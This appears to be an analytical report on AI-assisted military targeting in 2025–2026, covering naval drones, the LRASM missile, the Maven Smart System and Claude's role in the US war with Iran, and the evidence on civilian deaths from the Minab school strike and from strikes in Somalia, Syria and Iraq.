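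Turkey's transport ministry said uncrewed vessels struck the *Virat* again the next morning, but it had only "minor damage" and its 20 crew members were unhurt, according to AFP's *Black Sea Tanker That Sustained Blast Hit Again* (2025). The SSU's description may be fair for the *Kairos*, which caught fire, but it looks exaggerated for the *Virat*. Turkey was running the rescue and had less reason than the SSU to misstate the damage.

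Software that recognises ships by shape would have been of limited use in this attack, because many tankers look alike and the attackers needed to know that these two belonged to Russia's shadow fleet. They could have learned this from AIS signals or other intelligence.

On 8 July 2026 a Sea Baby hit another tanker, the *Blue*, according to РБК-Україна's *Дрон Sea Baby влетів у танкер "тіньового флоту" РФ у Чорному морі*. The Ukrainian news site Regionews reports substantial damage and places the attack near occupied Yalta. Σταύρου (2026), in *Sea Baby*, reports that the boat avoided defensive fire on the way. This does not show that AI was steering, because a pilot could make the same turns, and footage of the boat would not show who or what was in control. The claim of success comes from the SSU, and no inspection of the hull has been published.

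The best physical evidence of a recent success comes from outside the Black Sea. On 22 November 2026, Ukrainian boats attacked the Russian corvette *Merkury* and the cargo ship *Angara* in the Libyan port of Benghazi. The SSU said it had used seven boats, which a mother ship carried to the area. *Beyond the Black Sea*, from the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that Libyan officials said at least four boats were intercepted and two hit the corvette. If both counts are right, at most three of the seven boats reached a target. Satellite images from the same day show the *Merkury* capsized and mostly under water.

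That attack provides little evidence about the Sea Baby, however. The naval analyst H I Sutton identified one of the boats as a different type, the Sargan 3000, according to BlackSeaNews' *СБУ підтвердила причетність до знищення корвета «Меркурий» та ураження судна MV Angara*. The SSU's account, as relayed there, does not explain how operators controlled the boats or mention AI.

Underwater attacks could require more autonomy, because radio signals barely penetrate seawater and a submerged drone cannot use Starlink. In December 2025 Ukraine released a video of a naval drone striking a Russian submarine. Solohub mentions the strike but not how the drone found its target, so the software's role is unclear from that account.

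Attacks have also become less likely to succeed. Thirteen told AP that the campaign had probably "reached a plateau", with Russian warships rarely going more than 40 km from port. Two naval officers who work with a coalition supporting Ukraine later said that the boats' success rate had plummeted because of Russian countermeasures, according to The Maritime Executive.

### LRASM and choosing a ship after launch

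The United States first used attack sea drones in combat in July 2026, when three hit Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base, according to Small Wars Journal's *American Sea Drones See Combat Debut* (2026). But the US Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) is a better example of a weapon that has to recognise its target. Aircraft launch it from hundreds of kilometres away. According to the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), the missile flies to an initial point, then uses its own sensors to locate and identify the target and guide itself in. These include an infrared sensor and one that detects radio signals.

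The missile has to search because the ship keeps moving. At an assumed speed of 900 km/h, the missile would take about 27 minutes to fly 400 km. A ship travelling at 20 knots could go about 16 km in that time, so it could be anywhere in a circle of roughly 850 square kilometres. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Completes First Phase of LRASM F-35C Flight Science Program* (2026) reports that the US Navy says LRASM can work from less precise information about the target's position.

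Suppose the circle contains the intended destroyer, a tanker and a fishing vessel. The missile's software has to identify the destroyer by comparing sensor data with stored information about ship types. If the destroyer has left, the missile should attack nothing, but a program that always picked the closest match would hit one of the civilian ships. Requiring a closer match would make that less likely, but the missile might then reject the real destroyer. The Navy has not published LRASM's rate for either error.

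In an early test, a B-1B bomber sent updates to the missile in flight. The missile then switched to autonomous guidance, found and verified a target representing a moving ship, and hit it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. People had chosen what to attack, but the software made the final identification. If a crew assigns one particular ship, this is similar to an air-to-air missile finding the aircraft a pilot selected. But the software selects which ship to sink if the crew lets the missile attack any ship of a certain type in an area.

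Public descriptions don't make fully clear how much of the targeting the missile does by itself. Δημητράτος (2026) writes in *LRASM* that it can find the most powerful enemy ships by itself and strike their most vulnerable points. DOT&E describes it more narrowly, referring to identifying "the target" but not to ranking ships by importance.

Independent evidence of performance is also limited. Tests in fiscal year 2024 showed that LRASM 1.1 could hit a target in "benign conditions", but DOT&E did not have enough data to judge whether it would be effective in combat. According to Army Recognition, the full assessment was still pending in June 2026 and will be classified. That year a B-2 bomber hit the decommissioned USS *Juneau* with an LRASM in an exercise, Air Data News reports. The old ship had no crew to defend it, so it was a much easier target than a warship among civilian traffic.

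No public report confirms that LRASM has been used in combat, although the Navy announced on 1 December 2026 that it had received its 500th. The United States fired more than 1,000 of a related land-attack missile, the JASSM-ER, in the first four weeks of the war with Iran, according to a source quoted by Fortune (2026). TWZ's *U.S. Striking Iranian Navy Ships With Ballistic Missiles* reports that American forces also destroyed 50 Iranian naval vessels in the first ten days, using artillery, fighters, bombers and sea-launched missiles. Some of those aircraft types can carry LRASM, and CENTCOM said it had used "special capabilities" that it would not list, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Weapons of ‘Epic Fury’*. LRASM may therefore have been used without disclosure, but there is no public combat record from which to judge how well it distinguishes between ships.

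## The Maven Smart System in the war with Iran

Unlike the drones and missiles described so far, which carry their software to the target, the Maven Smart System runs in the command centre. It is a decision-support system that suggests targets and weapons, but people give the order to strike. US forces used it in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. These totals are evidence of a very fast campaign, but not of how carefully officers checked the targets or whether the strikes achieved their purpose.

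### From drone footage to a targeting system

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, after its drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had for years recorded far more video than analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites a similar problem with the volume of satellite images. In 2022, an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts.

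Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested against working on military AI. Palantir, a company that makes software for combining and analysing data, took over soon afterwards. "Maven" still refers to the whole programme, including its image-recognition software. The Maven Smart System is the Palantir-built platform that officers use to view and act on the results.

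The Maven Smart System had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir says the number doubles every six months, and CSIS infers from this that the system had about 80,000 users a year later. In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered that the system become a permanent programme with its own budget line. The Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in 2027.

### From a sensor to a strike

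US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has since added more. Its sources include drone video, satellite images, radar signals and electronic communications. Computer-vision software searches the images and draws a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts can confirm or correct the label.

These labels can be unreliable. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder the software, and that its accuracy can drop below 30% in deserts where the weather quickly changes the landscape. The figure could refer to missed targets, false alarms or both, and the software may have improved since. But Iran has a lot of desert, so the analysts' corrections could matter a lot there.

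The system then has to combine reports that may concern the same object. Suppose a satellite image shows a possible missile launcher at 10:00, and a drone films one 3 km away at 10:06. A truck driving at 30 km/h would cover that distance in six minutes, so there may be one launcher or two. If the software wrongly merges the reports, the list will be missing a launcher. If it wrongly keeps them separate, planners may send two strikes and later count two launchers destroyed.

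Combining sources can also pair a new image with an old database entry. If the database still lists a building as a barracks years after the soldiers left, a new image of the roof won't correct the entry. Outdated intelligence reportedly led to the strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the war.

According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), commanders can ask Maven to list targets of one type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. When an officer selects a target, Maven lists the aircraft and other forces that could attack it and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. For example, the nearest jet might arrive in ten minutes with a small bomb, and another in half an hour with a bomb that can penetrate a bunker. An officer has to judge whether the target will still be there when the second jet arrives.

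The officer can order the strike on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to do this work in eight or nine systems, "literally moving detections left and right". Using one screen saves time and prevents copying errors, but fewer people may then see each target before the attack.

After a strike, drones and satellites film the damage. Klare writes that the system can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. Mistakes at this stage carry over into the next target list. If a report wrongly describes a launcher as destroyed, the launcher drops off the list and nobody attacks it again.

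### What Claude and Lattice added

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, to classified networks, and Claude then powered the language functions in Maven. Computer vision finds objects in pictures, whereas a language model can search reports, answer questions and summarise long lists. Language models can also take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time, according to Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images for the US government. An analyst might ask which warehouses trucks visited on the nights before missile launches.

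According to Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), Claude helped planners in the war sort information and decide on targets and priorities. US press reports relayed by The Jerusalem Post also credit Claude with suggesting hundreds of targets during the planning and providing precise coordinates. Presumably Claude took the coordinates from records already in Maven. They would still need checking, because language models sometimes produce plausible but wrong details, and an error of 0.01 degrees in latitude moves the aim point by 1.1 km.

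Some of the language tools are used for tasks other than choosing targets. One helps staff apply the rules on sharing secret information with allies. The Pentagon has since moved to replace Claude because of a dispute with Anthropic over how the military may use it.

Much less is known about Lattice, a platform made by the defence company Anduril. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by a US Air Force officer, says only that Lattice combined sensor data to support "situational awareness and autonomous operations".

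Exercises show more clearly what Lattice can do. In one run by Central Command, more than ten teams connected their sensors to Lattice so that operators could detect and track drones on a single display, according to Anduril's account, relayed in Unmanned Airspace's *Sensor integration efforts demonstrated at CENTCOM C-UAS exercise*. *What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise* (Vincent, 2026) describes US forces using Lattice as command software against drones again that September. Lattice may therefore have done more to defend bases in the war than to choose targets in Iran, but no public account settles this. During the war, the US Army also awarded Anduril a contract worth up to $20 billion that includes Lattice, The Jerusalem Post reports.

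### A thousand targets in a day

The figure for the first 24 hours appears in Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) and many other reports. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the 38-day total, according to Lopez's *Epic Fury quelled for now, objectives accomplished, U.S. forces remain ready* (2026), written for the Pentagon's news service. Two totals from the weeks between allow an estimate of how the pace changed. Admiral Cooper of Central Command gave 5,500 on 11 March, and Caine gave 11,000 after 30 days, according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth impressed with Centcom troops, 'wartime speed' during Epic Fury*.

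| Period | Targets struck, roughly | Average per day | Average time between targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| Days 2 to 12 | 4,500 | 410 | 3.5 minutes |
| Days 13 to 30 | 5,500 | 310 | 4.7 minutes |
| Days 31 to 38 | 2,000 | 250 | 5.8 minutes |

The first day's pace averaged about 42 targets an hour. Officers did not have to find and approve new targets at that rate, because the United States chose when to start the war and could prepare a list. Planning a day's air missions normally takes 72 hours, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, so most crews flying on the first day probably had their targets before the war began.

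Caine's total includes 4,000 "dynamic" targets, which came up after the aircraft had taken off, on average about 105 a day, or one every 14 minutes. The other roughly 9,000 were presumably on a list before takeoff. The number of dynamic targets is the best public measure of how many decisions officers made in a hurry.

It is also hard to say how much of the pace was due to AI. CSIS calls 1,000 targets in a day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Yet Cooper described the opening as nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 assault on Iraq, which US forces carried out without Maven. The two comparisons conflict if both refer to targets per day, but they may be based on different measures.

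The reduction in staff is easier to measure. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell with more than 2,000 people. No enemy was trying to deceive the soldiers in these exercises, but even a much smaller reduction in wartime would be large.

Cooper's best-known claim, made on 11 March, was that AI tools could cut some processes from hours or even days to seconds. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) notes that he did not identify the systems. More importantly, he did not specify which processes he meant.

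Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said that before these tools his staff spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. In a ten-hour job, that leaves 18 minutes for analysis. If software did all the collecting instantly, the job would take only those 18 minutes, making it about 33 times as fast. To finish the whole job in seconds, analysts would have to cut nearly all of their analysis time too. Cooper also said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", so he probably meant that only the collecting and sorting take seconds.

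Faster proposals can still pressure the people who approve them. Vice Admiral Whitworth, then director of the NGA, said in 2025 that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets on the battlefield". That is 24 times the rate at which US forces struck targets on the first day. If an officer needed ten minutes to review each proposal, reviewing 1,000 an hour would take 167 officers. A team of 20 could review only 120. The commander could add reviewers or ignore low-ranked proposals without weakening the review, but telling the team to hurry would weaken it.

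The strike totals cannot reveal how long officers spent on each target, because the time available also depends on the number of reviewers:

average review time = reviewers × minutes worked by each ÷ targets

One reviewer working all 24 hours would have had 86 seconds for each of the first 1,000 targets. Twenty reviewers working in parallel for the same 24 hours would have had 29 minutes per target. If officers had approved 700 of the targets before the war, the same 20 reviewers would have had 96 minutes for each of the remaining 300.

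The military has not published how many people reviewed the proposals, how long they took or what share they rejected. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, calls the review windows "exceedingly small" in the Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 26 November 2026), but gives no measurement. CSIS asserts that Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but gives no measurement either.

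Even official investigators might struggle to reconstruct the reviews. The US military told Airwars it had "no way of knowing" whether AI had helped select the target of a particular strike in 2024.

### The hunt for mobile launchers

Faster targeting should help against evasive targets such as Iran's mobile missile launchers. A launcher is a large vehicle that carries, raises and fires a missile. Iran keeps its launchers in tunnels and caves, drives them out to fire and then hides them again. Efforts to hunt such vehicles in the 1991 and 2003 wars with Iraq had "limited results", according to the missile researcher Fabian Hoffmann, quoted by Hvylya.

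A launcher is most vulnerable when it is out in the open. Kasapoğlu (2026) explains in *Between Attrition and Adaptation*, a study for the Hudson Institute, that crews need hours to prepare Iran's older liquid-fuelled missiles but only minutes for solid-fuelled ones. If a launcher fires 10 km from its tunnel and drives back at 40 km/h, it is underground again after 15 minutes. A targeting process that takes an hour will miss it, while one that takes five minutes leaves ten for the weapon to arrive. Faster targeting doesn't help if the launcher stays in the tunnel, where cameras can't detect it.

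MQ-9 Reaper drones circled over Iran to find and strike launchers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9s Over Iran*. Some US aircraft also followed launchers back to their storage sites and destroyed them there. Both methods depend on keeping an aircraft overhead for a long time. The number of these launchers that Maven's software detected first is not public, nor is the number that the crews would have found anyway.

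On 8 April, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said Iran's missile programme was "functionally destroyed", including the launchers. Estimates from US intelligence agencies and from Israel, which fought alongside the United States, were less sweeping and differed widely.

| Date in 2026 | Origin of the estimate | Launchers Iran still had | How it treats buried launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Israel | About 40% | As lost |
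| Early April | Israel | 20–25% | As lost |
| Early April | US intelligence | About 50% | May count them as surviving |
| Mid-April | US officials | Over 60% | Includes about 100 that Iran had dug out |
| Early May | US intelligence | 70–75% | Not specified |

Israel thought Iran had about 470 launchers before the war. Its figure for March included roughly 200 destroyed and 80 trapped in tunnels, according to *US intelligence said to assess around half of Iran's missile launchers*. Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues report the rival estimates from early April in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*. They write that much of the gap may come from how each side counted the buried launchers.

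*For Iran, Flexing Control Over Waterway Is New Deterrent* (Mazzetti, Entous and Barnes, 2026) reported that Iran could reach half of its launchers when the ceasefire began and then recovered about 100 more that had been buried. If Iran started with 470, it then had access to 335, or 71%. US intelligence estimates from May were similar, at 75% in *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump's Hormuz blockade for months* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) and 70% in *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

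US forces knew where the tunnels were but could not destroy many of the launchers inside. Commanders had a limited stock of bunker-busting bombs and wanted to keep some for a possible war in Asia, so they often sealed the entrances instead. Better targeting software would not have solved this problem. Britzky and colleagues write that many launchers also survived by firing and then moving, and better software might have helped against those.

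Cooper rejected the 70% figure in May but declined to give his own in public, according to Jewish Insider's *Iranian capabilities severely degraded, CENTCOM head testifies* (2026). In his written testimony, *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper Before the House Committee on Armed Services* (2026), he says US forces "destroyed or buried much of" Iran's missiles, launchers and long-range drones. That wording groups destroyed weapons with buried ones that Iran could dig out.

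There are good reasons to distrust all of these numbers. Iran reportedly had about 2,500 ballistic missiles before the war, and Cooper testified that American and allied defences intercepted more than 1,500. That would leave fewer than 1,000, or under 40%, even if strikes destroyed none. Yet US intelligence put the surviving stockpile at about 70%. Iran finished assembling some missiles during this time, but hardly enough to explain the difference. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* quotes Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of the Iranian military, as saying such estimates can be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information".

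The hunt for launchers had an effect while it lasted. Caine said that by 10 March Iran's ballistic missile attacks had fallen by 90%, and Kasapoğlu writes that the pressure on launchers limited Iran's salvos even when it had plenty of missiles. A crew that expects to be attacked as soon as it leaves its tunnel may stay inside. Iran may also have been saving missiles, but the campaign probably suppressed many more launchers than it destroyed. The suppression lasts only as long as aircraft keep watching the tunnel exits.

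### Safer crews and an unfinished war

Cooper argues that the campaign met its military objectives in under 40 days and that Iran "can no longer attack with that mass and scale", the U.S. Department of War reports. Officials also credit AI with protecting American aircrews. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told senators that a small team had used AI tools to send cockpits and drone crews warnings about Iranian threats.

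The warnings came from top-secret intelligence, which the software converted to a lower classification in two or three seconds instead of 20 to 30 minutes, according to *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026). A jet flying at 800 km/h covers about 270 km in 20 minutes but less than 700 metres in three seconds, so the older process could easily have delivered a warning too late.

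Conley said data showed that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft", but the Air Force has not published the data, and he did not say the tool was part of Maven. A congressional report counted 42 US aircraft lost or damaged, 25 of them drones (Scanlon, 2026, *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged*). Losses might have been higher without the warnings, so the count doesn't contradict Conley. But sending drones on dangerous missions also kept pilots safe, so it is hard to tell how much the software helped.

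Feldstein doesn't dispute that the targeting was fast, but he told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were surprised when speed and scale did not bring victory. Iran has continued to attack US forces and tankers, and few ships use the Strait of Hormuz. In November US officials estimated that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, and according to an intelligence estimate it could build about 50 more a month. At that rate it would need 20 months to make 1,000, so Cooper was right in May that rebuilding would be slow, but Iran evidently did not have to wait years to begin.

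The target list illustrates Feldstein's point. On 11 March President Trump reportedly said there was "practically nothing left to target", and US forces then struck about 7,500 more targets in four weeks. In July, Cooper reportedly told the White House that the list was "mostly exhausted", two months after US intelligence had concluded that Iran still had most of its launchers. A target list includes only what someone has found and thinks a weapon can usefully hit, so it can run out while launchers remain in caves. Similarly, a sonar operator can check every contact while an undetected mine remains on the seabed.

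This supports Feldstein's view that the number of targets struck is a poor measure of success, but it doesn't show that speed caused the failure. John Arquilla, a defence scholar, argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (2026) that strategic air power "failed yet again" against Iran even with AI, which implies that the problem is older than Maven. A slower campaign would have given Iran more time to hide its launchers, and former officials told Newsweek that the software had largely worked as designed. Humans decided to treat a long list of strikes as a route to victory.

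Feldstein also worries that one design flaw can affect many targets when the same software assembles the intelligence for all of them. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that the greatest risk is that nobody "checks the answer afterwards". In his experience, unchallenged false assumptions often led to civilian deaths, and software that copies existing procedures could repeat those errors faster. He added that militaries don't get features that would help prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

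## What is known about AI targeting and civilian deaths

There is little public evidence on whether AI targeting causes or prevents civilian deaths. Most of it concerns a strike on a school in Iran, American strikes in Somalia before and after Project Maven was introduced there, and two smaller attacks in Syria and Iraq. The US military has not published a full account of what the software did in any of these cases.

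### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Earlier totals were higher. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials for at least 168 dead, and *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) gives about 180.

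The evidence that the United States carried out the strike is strong. Shalev (2026) reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that the weapon was a Tomahawk, which only the United States fired in this war. Shalev adds that Admiral Cooper of CENTCOM conceded on 19 May that the Pentagon's own inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Two people with knowledge of the matter had told The Washington Post (2026) much the same in March. In July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the Trump administration had still not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit.

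The UN mission reported in September that US forces had aimed at the school building itself and had not hit it by accident while attacking the military site next door (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The missiles therefore seem to have gone where they were sent, and the mistake lay in the choice of target. But the fact that US forces aimed at the building does not mean they knew it was a school.

The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime, a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Reports differ on which crime it found. EconoTimes quotes "making a civilian object the object of an attack", while Shalev quotes a finding of an indiscriminate attack. The mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply.

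As far as the public record shows, the Pentagon has not released its findings on the Iran school strike. Cooper said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end". Lawmakers demanded the results on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The military had also delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report relayed by The Jerusalem Post in *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the November midterm elections. By 23 October the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

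### How the school became a target

The school stands less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It was inside the base's perimeter until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Livingstone. People involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the school as a Guards facility. If so, the records were about ten years out of date.

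The New York Times (2026) suggests that one reason for the neglect was that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China. But the information may have been available. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note and the military's computer systems did not share information.

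Outdated intelligence is the best supported explanation, and human error probably explains why nobody corrected it. Both explanations rest on anonymous accounts, and some of the newspapers' sources may be the same people. Only the Pentagon's report could show who missed the note and whether anyone looked at a recent image before the attack.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that the early speculation about AI's role was wrong. Bloomberg's sources said that the Maven Smart System included the school among the sites it recommended for attack, and that some CENTCOM personnel trusted its recommendations too much. Both accounts could be accurate. People may have left a false entry in the database, Maven may have turned the entry into a recommendation, and other people may have approved it without checking.

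If that is what happened, the recognition software repeated a human mistake rather than misidentifying a school as a barracks, and a planner working from a paper list in 2003 could have done the same. Maven may still have contributed by making the entry look more reliable than it was, or by leaving less time for someone to notice the error, but neither effect has been established. It is also unclear which part of Maven produced the recommendation. The New York Times reports that Claude, the language model connected to Maven, does not directly create targets.

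David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is very likely right, since Maven does not order strikes, but that does not show how much the human relied on the software.

The lack of a civilian-harm assessment may matter more than any of this. Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site before the strike, and linked their absence to staff cuts. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Pentagon launched a civilian-protection programme in 2022, which called for real-time mapping of where civilians were, and that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year. They were speaking generally, but a specialist looking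 for civilians would have had a good chance of noticing a school.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike can't show whether AI targeting makes civilian deaths more or less common. On 18 November 2026 Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, and The Intercept, a US news site, published an analysis of four years of strikes in Somalia. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, takes the starting date from the journalist Katrina Manson, who writes in her book *Project Maven* that Maven reached Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed, in December 2017.

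Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. The analysis is a simple comparison of its records for the two years on either side of Maven's arrival. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
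| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times as many |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times as many |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | up 32% |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | up about 40% |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths are therefore due to more strikes, and about 19 to more deaths per strike.

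Even the higher rate of harm could be due to chance. About 9 of the 64 strikes (one in seven) caused harm, compared with about 31 of the 153 (one in five). If the underlying risk had not changed, a gap this large would still occur about one time in four.

Changes in US policy are an obvious alternative explanation. The Intercept reported in 2019 that in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted a requirement for near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, a retired brigadier general who had commanded US special operations in Africa, said the change led to airstrikes that would not have happened before. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes and made more use of private contractors.

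The comparison cannot separate the effect of Maven from the effect of these changes, so deaths could have risen just as much without the software. The old rules applied for about the first 15 months of the "before" period, and the new rules applied for the remaining nine months and the whole "after" period.

The timing of the strikes points more to the rule change than to Maven. The Intercept reported 14 strikes in 2016, or 1.2 a month. AFP's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate* (2019) cites Amnesty's counts of 34 US strikes between Trump's declaration and the end of 2017, about 3.8 a month, and 47 in 2018, about 3.9 a month. The monthly rate roughly tripled after the rules changed, then stayed almost the same during Maven's first year.

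The rate of strikes tripled again in early 2019, with 24 strikes in two months. No public record connects these strikes to Maven, but the software may have contributed to the rise if staff needed a year to learn it or engineers needed a year to improve it. One of its purposes was to help find more targets and strike them faster.

The number of civilians killed is also uncertain. On 2 August 2018, a US strike killed four people in a vehicle north-west of Mogadishu. US Africa Command said all four were terrorists, although in its internal file it assessed only two as armed. Amnesty interviewed seven people and concluded that three of the dead, a businessman and two well-diggers, were civilians.

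Africa Command's totals are far too low to be a useful check on Airwars's. By 2019 the command had publicly admitted two civilian deaths in a decade of strikes, while Amnesty had found credible evidence of 14 in five strikes. The command has acknowledged 106 airstrikes in Somalia in 2026 but no longer shares casualty estimates or assessments of civilian harm, according to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026).

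*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), The Intercept's version of the analysis, has an accurate headline that readers could easily take as a claim about cause. The article concludes more carefully that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Airwars' figures support this, since harm per strike did not fall, but they are also consistent with Maven having a small benefit that looser rules outweighed.

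The early software was probably too inaccurate to bring a large benefit. According to Manson, the first models' detection accuracy was sometimes below 10% in unfamiliar terrain. They may have done better in Somalia, because their developers had trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. But the developers also seem to have treated the country as a place to experiment. Colin Carroll, Maven's integration lead, called it "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.

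### A van in Syria and a student in Iraq

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. Shabibi, relying on Manson's book, writes that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack on it.

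The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. He told the US broadcaster NPR that the three had finished work at an olive press and were driving home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

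This is the clearest known link between the software and particular casualties, because the commander might never have attacked the vehicle without the detection. Yet as far as the published account goes, the software was right that there was a vehicle on the road. Presumably a person judged the vehicle to be a threat, with a raid under way about 300 metres from it. A program that detects more vehicles gives a commander more chances to make that judgement and get it wrong.

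In the second case, the military has admitted the civilian death, but the link to AI targeting is weaker. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Later that month, Schuyler Moore, then CENTCOM's chief technology officer, said Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets: "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats."

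Up to three civilians were reportedly killed, and the Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian casualty. Airwars identified the victim as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. His brother said Abdul-Rahman was standing a few metres from a parked car when a missile hit it. The family received a letter of condolence but, according to the brother, no compensation.

CENTCOM's statements about this strike are hard to reconcile. A spokesperson first said that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point", then said that CENTCOM had no way of knowing whether the strike was one of those Moore had described. Investigators may have found no indication of AI use because they did not check for it. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

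Even if Maven did mark the car, its recognition may not have been at fault. The car could have been a legitimate target, and al-Rawi could have died because the strike went ahead while he stood beside it. In that case, better recognition of cars would not have saved him, though software that detected pedestrians or an analyst who noticed him might have.

### The argument that AI spares civilians

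Supporters of these systems argue that better recognition should mean fewer mistakes. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The company has an interest in saying so, but the argument is reasonable. Software could compare each target on a list with the latest satellite image and flag any building that had changed since the file was written. At Minab, such a check could have detected the new wall. Software could also warn when people entered the area around a target.

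Palantir gave no figures with its statement, and the Pentagon has published no comparison of civilian harm in strikes with and without AI. A drug company that claimed its product saved lives would have to show how many patients died with and without it, rather than just say that the product worked precisely.

Anyone making the claim also needs to specify whether it refers to deaths per strike or total deaths. If software halved civilian deaths per strike but let a military carry out three times as many strikes, total deaths would rise by half. In Somalia, deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58% just to keep the minimum toll at 25 as the number of strikes rose from 64 to 153. Semafor similarly writes that autonomous weapons could prove safer on average but still cause deadly errors on a large scale.

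More strikes can sometimes reduce overall harm. A precise strike may replace an artillery barrage or a ground assault that would have killed more people, or it may destroy a launcher before its crew fires at a city. A fair assessment would compare the strikes with what the military would have done without the software, which is harder to establish than the number of strikes or deaths.

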